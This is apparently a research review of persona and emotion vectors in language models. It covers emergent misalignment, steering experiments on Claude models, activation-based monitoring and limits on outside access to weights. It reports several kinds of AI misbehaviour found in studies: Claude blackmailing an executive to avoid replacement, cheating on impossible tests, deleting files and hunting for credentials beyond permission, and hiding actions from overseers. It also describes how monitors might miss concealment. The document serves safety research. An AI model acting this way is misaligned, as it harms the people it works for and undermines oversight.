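The models differ most on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that training on it led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Nadaf could not reproduce the security-course control in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on code presented as educational were misaligned in 4.5% to 8.0% of answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for ordinary insecure code. These rates are low enough to be noisy, but there is no sign that the smaller model responded to the code's apparent intent as GPT-4o did. A frontier model might be better at inferring what kind of person would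 write its training data, which would make it more vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

### Explanations that need no persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and averaged each model's activations over the prompts in a harmful dataset, before any fine-tuning. They then measured how far 822 unrelated prompts lay from that average:

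distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper argues that a model that had switched to an evil persona should behave badly everywhere. When models were simply told to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

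I find this convincing as an account of where misalignment appears, but less so as an argument against personas. A model could use a villain persona mainly on prompts that resemble its training data. The correlation also looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer. The average for prompted evil is near zero, but individual models range from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma.

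Their results on directions are a more serious challenge. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the one from insecure code was unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. The format of the data also matters, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The "convergent" direction seems to be shared mainly by models trained on similar kinds of conversation.

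In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona feature rose after training on either code or advice. Both results can be true. Suppose one dataset changes a model's activations by (1, 3, 0) and another by (1, 0, 3). Both strengthen the first entry equally, but the cosine similarity between the changes is 0.1. An SAE could find the shared entry, while the other entries would dominate a difference of means. Running an SAE on the Olmo models would show whether they also share a persona feature.

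Other researchers explain emergent misalignment by the geometry of features. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the direction for insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the one for toxic speech, moving a model's activations 10 units along the first would also move them 3 units along the second. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues that supports this idea. This explanation does not require the model to infer anything about the author of its training data. But it only explains why training strengthens a toxic feature, and does not contradict the evidence that the feature then causes harm.

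### Newer closed models

Emergent misalignment still occurs in some later models. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4.1 misaligned in about 50% of answers, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. This result is about behavior, so it doesn't show whether the same features are responsible.

In later OpenAI work, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared good and bad answers to the same prompt to estimate which features had made the bad answer more likely. They did this for a broadly misaligned model and for one that validated users' beliefs too readily. The same feature ranked first in both models. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40, more than any other feature they tested. But it is most active on heated political writing, and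 they call it "provocative" rather than a persona. They do not name the model, so we cannot tell whether this feature replaced the toxic persona in a newer system or was in GPT-4o all along.

OpenAI has released its test questions, its graders and the code that generates its training data, so outside researchers can repeat its fine-tuning on open models. But they cannot measure the distances that Li and colleagues used, or check whether GPT-4o's toxic persona corresponds to the jailbreak persona in Gemma, because both require GPT-4o's activations. OpenAI could make the second check possible without releasing the weights, by publishing how strongly its toxic persona feature responds to each document in a large public set. Others could then see whether Gemma's feature ranks the documents the same way.

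## What Anthropic has found inside Claude

OpenAI searched GPT-4o for the features behind one kind of misbehavior. Anthropic has used a wider set of methods on its Claude models, including the persona vectors that researchers first tried on small open models. When one of these methods works in Claude, that is evidence that the method transfers. There is much less evidence that Claude and open models are structurally similar, because few researchers have measured the same thing in both.

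### Role-play features in Claude Haiku 3.5

A short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported an early result. When Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models, was given the system prompt "You are a preschool student" and asked about the square root of 27, it said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly without the prompt, or with one that cast it as a graduate student.

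The researcher, Isaac Kauvar, traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate which others to produce an output. The prompt activated features for preschool-age children, although it mentions no age, and these activated features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the answer "I don't know." A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, who still answered, so it seems to matter only in combination with the preschooler persona. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered.

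Some of the features are active on examples of children speaking, and others when the Assistant role-plays on instruction. Steering with a single feature changed the model's identity. When asked its age, Haiku normally explains that it is an AI made by Anthropic, but with steering it said "I'm 5 years old!"

This loosely resembles the role-play features that *Many Are My Names* describes in Gemma and Llama. It also shows a persona affecting both the model's tone and which knowledge it uses. But it is one graph of one prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary work a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

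### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A much larger study followed in April 2026. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model.

For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels it, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, then across all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in a set of neutral conversations, because these were unlikely to reflect emotion.

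The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

To test whether the vectors affect what Claude prefers, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 choose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

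The researchers then steered on the words describing half the activities and left the other half alone. The blissful vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with the blissful vector and 15% with the hostile one. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation had best tracked Claude's preferences beforehand also tended to change them most when steered with (a correlation of 0.85).

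That correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the 35 vectors to cover the full range from negative to positive. The steering was also strong, at half the typical length of an activation. Adding the bliss vector to the words for an activity may change what the activity seems to be, not just how much Claude wants to do it.

In the arrangement of the emotions, the first principal component explained 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, close to what Hollowell found in Gemma 2 27B. The second explained 15% and roughly tracked intensity (a correlation of 0.66). These results, set beside Hollowell's, are the nearest thing to a published structural comparison between Claude and an open model. But Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, since a simple text-embedding model might produce something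 similar from the same stories.

Emotion vectors differ from persona vectors in that the same vector is active whichever character has the emotion. In dialogues, Sonnet 4.5 represented the current speaker's emotions with one set of directions and the other speaker's with a nearly perpendicular set. Both sets stayed much the same when "Human" and "Assistant" were replaced with generic names. The researchers found no emotion vectors specific to the Assistant, but they can't rule them out.

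The researchers also looked for a lasting mood, which would be closer to a trait, and didn't find one. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers then trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character wasn't expressing it. It did well on held-out dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

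### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect misbehavior. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant named Alex. It learns that a newer system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the transition is having an affair. In another, it must write code that passes impossible tests, such as one that requires adding 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. It can admit that the task is impossible, or cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

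The researchers steered at 0.05 times the typical activation length, a tenth of the strength they used for preferences:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Toward calm | 0% | 0% |

The effect on cheating also held across seven impossible tasks. The cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering toward it. The calm vector reduced the rate from about 65% to 10% over the same range of strengths.

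The happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion was pleasant did not determine its effect. The angry vector increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. In a separate test, the calm, happy and loving vectors also made Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsh. A developer who added the calm vector to prevent blackmail might therefore also make the model more sycophantic.

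Vectors of equal strength had very different effects, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain them. The blackmail rates are harder to apply to the model people used. They come from an earlier snapshot, because the final version was so aware of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario.

### Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

The researchers applied the same emotion vectors to Sonnet 4.5's base model and compared activations just before the Assistant's reply with those in the post-trained model. The pattern across emotions was similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding," "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. These changes were about equal for both kinds of question.

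The replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model the wisest AI they had ever met, the base model's reply sounded flattered, while the post-trained model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

This fits the view that post-training adjusts representations the model already had. It is weaker evidence than the work on OLMo, where Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted new vectors at each stage of training. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that their vectors meant the same thing in both versions of Sonnet, so they could not tell whether the directions had changed.

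### Persona vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

The most direct test of persona vectors in a frontier model is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the company's most capable model when the card came out in April, and only selected partners could use it. Anthropic extracted the persona vectors using Chen and colleagues' method. It also extracted emotion vectors and trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

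Anthropic wanted to know why Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers took transcripts from internal use, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there. The model was less likely to do harm if it first wrote out some reasoning.

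They then steered with a large panel of vectors and found three groups with reliable effects:

| Vectors | Examples | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigorous personas | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Anthropic was somewhat surprised by the effect of the emotions. The company suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions and rigorous personas push it to stop and think, much as unhappy people tend to ruminate.

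Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. Before a destructive action, positive emotion vectors were more active than in comparable transcripts, and negative emotion and rigor vectors were less active. But in the comparison transcripts, the model went on to write out its reasoning, so the vectors may predict whether the model is about to reason, regardless of how harmful its next action is. Harmless actions taken without deliberation would have been a useful second comparison.

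Two other details make the size of the steering effect hard to judge. Anthropic plotted the difference between steering toward a vector and steering away from it, and most of that difference could come from just one of the two, as it did with the refusal direction in Mistral. The three groups are also the ones that stood out from a large panel, and selecting groups this way tends to exaggerate effects.

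Even so, this is good evidence that persona vectors can influence a frontier model during real work. Mythos Preview was choosing commands, whereas the open models that Zeng and colleagues tested for agentic traits only described what they would do. The tests on Mythos Preview used earlier versions, in which destructive actions were more common than in the final one.

The experiment confirms less about how personas are organized. In Mythos Preview, the "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors and the rigor vectors had opposite effects on destructive actions. In open models, traits such as conscientious and methodical lie near the Assistant end of the main component. Calm was also among the traits closest to the Assistant in Gemma, though a calm personality is not quite the same as a peaceful feeling. If both kinds of vector point toward the Assistant in Claude, steering toward it could make destructive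 actions either more or less common.

The results of the two Claude studies also appear to conflict. Adding calm made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to cheat or blackmail, while adding peacefulness made Mythos Preview more destructive. The difference may come from the type of misbehavior rather than the model. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned its way into blackmail under pressure, so calming it removed the motive. Mythos Preview took most of its destructive actions without stopping to reason. A safeguard against one kind of misbehavior could therefore make another worse, even in the same model.

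### Features that work in both directions

Steering along some of Mythos Preview's SAE features had effects that a simple threshold would miss. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. After the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to read them from a running program's memory. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points.

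Anthropic reran the episode while steering with this feature. Reducing the feature made the model stick to ordinary methods. Increasing it also made the model search less for credentials, because it declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehavior more common and a larger one made it rarer. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and its wrongness, so that a moderate increase makes the model more likely to consider the act, while a larger one triggers a refusal.

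Adding GPT-4o's toxic persona feature had a simpler effect and made the model behave worse. This may be because the feature represents a character who would do wrong, while the Mythos Preview feature represents the wrongdoing itself. A monitor should probably treat the two kinds of feature differently, because high activation of the second kind may mean that the model is about to refuse.

When the base and final post-trained versions of Mythos Preview read the same transcripts, the persona vectors for rigor were more active in the final version, while the emotion vectors were mostly similar. This suggests post-training made the model more disposed to deliberate. But cheating on tasks and overeagerness also became more common, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common.

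Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's causal effect often changed during post-training. In OLMo, post-training weakened some persona vectors but mostly preserved their effects. This difference somewhat supports the view that frontier training changes what researchers find, although the evidence comes from SAE features in one model and persona vectors in another.

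### Emotions or situations

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that the emotion vectors may represent features of the situation rather than emotions. These features include how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People use the language of desperation to describe being trapped, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will capture the situation as well as the emotion, and the situation may be what changes the model's behavior.

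Several results fit this account. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, yet steering with either made Mythos Preview more careful, as if both moved it into a situation that calls for care. When the model was trying to prove an unprovable statement, its desperation vector fell as soon as it settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a false proof. In the Tylenol test, the user felt great, so the "terrified" vector must have reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

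Other parts of the argument are weaker. A character can easily feel satisfied with a wrong proof. Peiris also thinks that if desperation caused the cheating, adding it should make the model sound desperate, but Sonnet 4.5 cheated in calm prose. People can act on an emotion without showing it, though, and the characters a model has learned to simulate may do the same. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the tone but not the outcome, when Sofroniew and colleagues found the reverse.

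The proposed test uses two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it wrote an exploit that disabled itself after running. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to a problem, submitted it, and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. SAE features for strategic manipulation were active in both, but the system card gives no emotion readings. If the emotion vectors did not change during these episodes, monitoring based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behavior.

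Peiris also suggests measuring how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. The unsafe-code feature's highest cosine similarity with any emotion vector was 0.13, so no single emotion vector accounts for more than about 2% of the feature's squared length.

These checks would be valuable to anyone building a monitor, and Anthropic could run them with tools it already has. They would not settle what the desperation vector represents, because concealment might be unemotional. A more informative test would separate the feeling from the situation in the stories, by writing about trapped characters who are serene and free characters who are desperate. If a vector built from these stories still increased cheating, the emotion would be the better explanation.

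The same doubt applies to persona vectors. A "cautious" vector might represent a careful character or a situation in which most people would take care. The ambiguity may not matter much for steering, but it matters a great deal for monitoring, because a dangerous task could activate the vector even when the model is being reckless.

### Repeating the emotion study in Gemma 4

Because Sofroniew and colleagues published their prompts, outsiders can repeat their study on open models. This tests whether a finding from a frontier model holds in a smaller one, the reverse of the usual question. *Gemotions*, an open project, repeated the study on Google's Gemma 4 31B, with the same 171 emotions and with 171,000 stories written by a Gemini model.

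The extraction worked. Near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had almost identical vectors (cosine similarity 0.97). The first principal component ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions at all 11 layers examined and explained 32% to 39% of the variation, compared with 26% in Sonnet 4.5.

The second component ran from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, and the project concludes that it does not clearly represent intensity. It may still resemble Claude's, since the second component in Sonnet 4.5 also had serene and reflective emotions at one end and angry and playful ones at the other. Correlating the two models' scores for the 171 emotions would show how well the components match.

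Another of the project's checks is less convincing than it looks. Thousands of web documents and thousands of chatbot conversations produced nearly the same ranking of emotions, with "reflective," "lonely" and "desperate" at the top of both. Desperation is unlikely to be the third most prominent emotion in ordinary chatbot conversations. The rankings may agree because the averages mostly reflect something common to all of Gemma's activations.

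The causal result is much weaker than in Claude:

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Gemma 4 31B | Sonnet 4.5, early snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Toward calm | 82% | 0% |
| None | 86% | 22% |
| Toward desperate | 89% | 72% |
| Away from calm | 91% | 66% |

The Gemma blackmail rates are in the expected order, and *Gemotions* presents them as demonstrating causal influence, but each rate comes from only 100 trials. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the largest one, between 82% and 91%, in about one of every 16 experiments. Gemma also blackmailed so often without steering that the rate had little room to rise.

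However, the blackmail rate could have fallen a long way, and adding calm barely reduced it. Gemma might depend less on these emotions, or the steering might have been too weak. The project steered at a single layer and compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, and Jeong found that even milder compression can distort emotion vectors. A fairer comparison would use an uncompressed model, more trials, and a scenario that produces blackmail about half the time.

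### The missing Assistant Axis and the monitors in use

Anthropic does not appear to have published an Assistant Axis for any Claude model, which is the most important gap in the evidence from Claude. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Claude's default persona lies at one end of its range of characters, whether it moves away from that position during conversations about distress, or whether activation capping would bring it back. Lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason, since Christina Lu, who led the Assistant Axis study, also co-wrote Anthropic's work on translating activations into text.

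The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what Anthropic now uses for monitoring. It starts with two copies of a model. One copy reads an activation and describes it in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction accurate, so a useful description has to carry information about the activation. The description can still contain invented details, because the training doesn't directly reward truth.

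The method doesn't need a list of traits or roles. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released trained versions for popular open models. Persona researchers could use these to compare models whose activations aren't directly comparable, by checking whether the descriptions they produce include similar characters at the same points in a conversation.

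Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's activations during training. It chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and flagged transcripts where a feature was unusually active. Another model sorted these transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one case, Mythos Preview had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active as it did so. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used the features as a direct training signal.

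The need for such monitoring has grown since September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on work that can improve safety within about 18 months and less on fully explaining how models work. Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

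Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one of the reasons for the change, and it also affects whether the Mythos Preview results can be trusted in newer models. In Mythos Preview, the cautious and analytical vectors reduced damage and increased written deliberation. If a newer model does more of its thinking without writing it out, the same vectors might still make it more careful, or they might only make it write more. Anthropic could find out by repeating the experiment on Mythos 5.2 and counting destructive actions separately in the runs where the model wrote no reasoning.

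## How restricted access to weights shapes the conclusions

Only Anthropic could settle several of the open questions about Claude by rerunning an experiment, and OpenAI is in the same position with GPT-4o. Developers of closed models usually let outsiders see only text, which limits what outsiders can learn about the models' personas. This restriction also limits which models researchers can study and affects which findings look general.

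### What each level of access allows

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as some activations, or the ability to fine-tune the model on the researcher's own data. White-box access lets the researcher read and change all the activations. Persona research needs a finer division, because reading activations and changing them support different claims:

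| Access | Persona claims that outsiders can test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether a model's character changes with context or a written reminder | ContextEcho on 23 models |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Whether narrow training data changes the character | Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o |
| Activations on request | How the model arranges its roles, and where a reply falls on an axis | Apparently none for a closed frontier model |
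| Full weights | Whether a direction causes behavior, through steering and capping | The Assistant Axis in three open models |
| Weights, checkpoints and training data | When a direction forms, and from what | Persona vectors during OLMo-3's pretraining |

Text from a closed model is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers may not know which version of the model or what system prompt produced it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that developers can change a closed model without announcing it. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% within three months in 2023, and researchers can no longer run either of the GPT-3.5 versions involved. Most closed chatbots also work from a hidden system prompt. This especially complicates persona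 research, because researchers use system prompts to create personas. A chatbot's cheerful manner might come from its weights or from an instruction in the hidden prompt.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that experiments on a closed model can show that a behavior exists but can't support claims about its mechanism. Emergent misalignment is a good example. Betley and colleagues could discover it because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could look for the toxic persona feature.

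Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its likeliest next tokens. These offer a very narrow view of the activations. Suppose a model must answer yes or no. If z is its final activation, and u₁ and u₂ are the fixed vectors it uses to score "yes" and "no", then

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u₁ − u₂)

The right-hand side is a projection, much like the one used to read a persona vector. An outsider who sees probabilities of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" can calculate it as log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. But the two words fix the direction of the projection, and it is measured at the last layer, whereas researchers usually take persona vectors from the middle of the network. Nobody can therefore use this method to read the Assistant Axis.

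### How well an open model stands in for a closed one

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used log-probabilities to test whether open models are good substitutes for closed ones. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, passages with yes-or-no questions. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much each deletion shifted the model's preference for yes or no. For a typical pairing of an open and a closed model, one model's answers accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's answers, but its reliance on each sentence accounted for only 40% of the variation in the other's reliance.

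The models seem to agree more on answers than on the reasons for them. Much of this gap arises because two models that both know the answer will agree on it, however differently they work. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on answers and agreement on reasons were much closer, at 50% and 43% for "true" questions and 41% and 43% for "false" ones. Either way, a typical open model explained less than half of the variation in what another model relied on.

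The models agreed much more often than average when Qwen 2.5 14B relied heavily on one sentence. In those cases, the same sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. A random guess would have matched 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. For the remaining questions, the models agreed 47% of the time. Strong, simple dependencies may carry over between models better than subtle ones, which would fit the finding that models agree on the first persona component and disagree on later ones.

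The measurements inside the open models are more worrying for persona research, because two models can look nearly identical on an internal measure that has little to do with their behavior. One model's attention to the text accounted for about 90% of the variation in another's, yet attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to the answer. Role scores that correlate across models could in principle have the same weakness, and researchers need to steer the models to find out.

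Chlenski and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers rather than characters, and left steering vectors for later work. They also had to exclude Claude and GPT-5 because those models don't provide log-probabilities.

### Choosing models that are available and fit the hardware

A model's weights take up about two gigabytes per billion parameters at 16-bit precision. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single GPU. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes, or at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen needs at least ten such GPUs, and a trillion-parameter model needs 25, not counting the memory used for computation.

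Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full test takes around 10 GPU-hours per trait, so testing an inventory of 53 traits on one fairly small model would take roughly 530 GPU-hours. They consider this too much computing time for routine audits. They also replaced the usual commercial judge with a model they could run themselves.

Lu and colleagues chose the three models in the Assistant Axis study to cover a range of families and sizes, according to Anthropic, but they could only use what developers had released. Only Gemma 2 27B had both a base and a post-trained version available, so it was the only model whose persona space they could compare before and after post-training. The evidence that persona space comes from pretraining is therefore from the family whose later components differ most from those of the other two. Qwen might well give the same result, but outsiders can't check without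 the base version of Qwen 3 32B.

### The same families in study after study

The table lists the models in ten of the main open-model studies and three studies of closed models:

| Study | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.5 7B | 3.1 8B | | |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 32B | 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 2 27B | |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | | | | OLMo-3 7B, Apertus 8B |
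| Zeng and colleagues | 3 8B | | | gpt-oss-20b |
| Yoo and colleagues | 3 32B | 3.3 70B | 2 27B | |
| Izawa and colleagues | 2.5 7B, 3 30B-A3B | 3.1 8B | 3 12B | |
| Kim and Han | 2.5 7B | 3.1 8B | 2 9B | Mistral 7B, Phi-4 |
| Vetter and colleagues | 2.5 7B | 3.1 8B | 2 9B, 3 27B | |
| Herrmann and colleagues | 2.5 14B, DeepSeek's 14B version | Nemotron Nano 8B | | Phi-4-reasoning |
| Costa and Vicente | 3 235B-A22B | | | |
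| Wang and colleagues | | | | GPT-4o |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | | | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Anthropic's system card | | | | Claude Mythos Preview |

Nine of the ten open-model studies used a Qwen model, and seven used a Llama model. Four used both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the pair that Chen and colleagues started with. Reusing a model makes results easier to compare. Zeng and colleagues, for example, studied two other models but tested their judge on answers from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, which had appeared in the original work. But a peculiarity of Qwen can also recur across papers, and readers can mistake it for a general property of language models.

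A small sample can also miss exceptions. If Kim and Han had left Gemma out of their anchor study, they would have reported an average similarity of 0.79 between families. With Gemma included, the average across all ten pairs is 0.55. Another unusual family could lower it further.

Agreement among three families leaves plenty of room for such exceptions. Suppose a finding fails in a share p of all model families. The chance that three families picked at random would all show it is

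(1 − p)³

which is still 5% when p is 0.63. So three successes in a row can't, on their own, rule out failure in most families. The argument that all these models learned from similar human text makes such a high failure rate unlikely, but that is a theoretical argument, and frontier models are hardly a random draw from the same pool. *Where is the Mind?* similarly calls the evidence for a structured persona space "promising but still limited", because it comes from one study of smaller open models with 275 roles.

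### Public methods and private results

Anthropic has developed much of its persona research in public, on other companies' models. The Assistant Axis paper was produced through Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors. Three of its five authors worked at Anthropic. The code is public, and anyone can chat with an ordinary model and a capped one in a demo from Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of models.

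Open weights make the work much easier to check. For instance, Anthropic's summary reports that capping reduced harmful answers by roughly 50%, while the paper reports nearly 60%. Anyone with enough computing power can run the code to measure the reduction themselves.

Anthropic extracted vectors from Mythos Preview using the method that Chen and colleagues had tested on Qwen and Llama. Outside researchers can confirm that the method works in Qwen, but they can't try a different layer in Mythos Preview, read the answers used to compute its vectors, or extract the vectors again. Publishing a method on open models therefore helps protect against flaws in the method but does little to protect against mistakes in applying it.

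Labs also choose which internal results to publish. Peiris listed the tools that Anthropic reported using on each kind of misbehavior in the Mythos Preview system card. For destructive actions, Anthropic reported both emotion vectors and SAE features. For cases where the model hid what it had done, it reported only SAE features, and for failed tasks that ended in cheating, it reported only emotion vectors. Anthropic could have used both tools in every case, since it used both to study the model's answers about its own circumstances.

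This may be innocent, since the concealment results are in the card's alignment assessment and the cheating results are in its welfare assessment, and different people may have used different tools for each. Peiris also acknowledges that Anthropic may have run the missing tests without reporting them. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic never ran a test or left it out because the result was awkward, and a company that wanted to monitor its models with emotion vectors would need to know which.

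Outsiders also can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on blackmail and destructive actions, even the parts that need only text, because Anthropic ran them on early versions of its models that customers never had access to. Anthropic had good reason to use those versions, since they misbehaved more often.

### Arguments over wider access

In practice, developers decide what access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as "highly limited" and predicts that such access will become more important as researchers reach the limits of what they can learn from text.

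Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that fuller access could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. An evaluator who works with several companies might carry one company's techniques to another. Knowing the details of a model's safety filters could help people get around them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which matters most just before a release.

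These risks depend heavily on what the developer shares. A persona vector from Claude would reveal the width of Claude's activations, but a table of the similarities among 275 role vectors would not, because 275 vectors span at most 275 dimensions however wide the model is. The table would contain 37,675 numbers and no weights, and it is all outsiders would need to compare Claude's arrangement of characters with Gemma's. Competitors might learn a little from it about how Anthropic trains Claude's character, but they can already learn a good deal by talking to Claude.

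Chlenski and colleagues argue that the models that most need this kind of research are the least open to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Persona monitoring seems especially prone to this. If a lab announces that it monitors a direction that researchers have validated in three open models, people could easily assume that someone independent has also checked it in the model they use.

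Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risks with measures routine in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reviews. A developer can also let researchers inspect activations through an interface while the weights stay on its servers. These arrangements seem adequate for most persona research, which needs activations averaged over many answers rather than long-term possession of the model. Steering is harder to allow safely, because anyone who can steer a frontier model toward "evil" can also use the steered model.

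### METR's redacted assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though on a different subject, suggests what a compromise on access might look like. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It had what it called "unprecedented access" to the company's internal data, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The data covered training runs, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, and METR also interviewed staff. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

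Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

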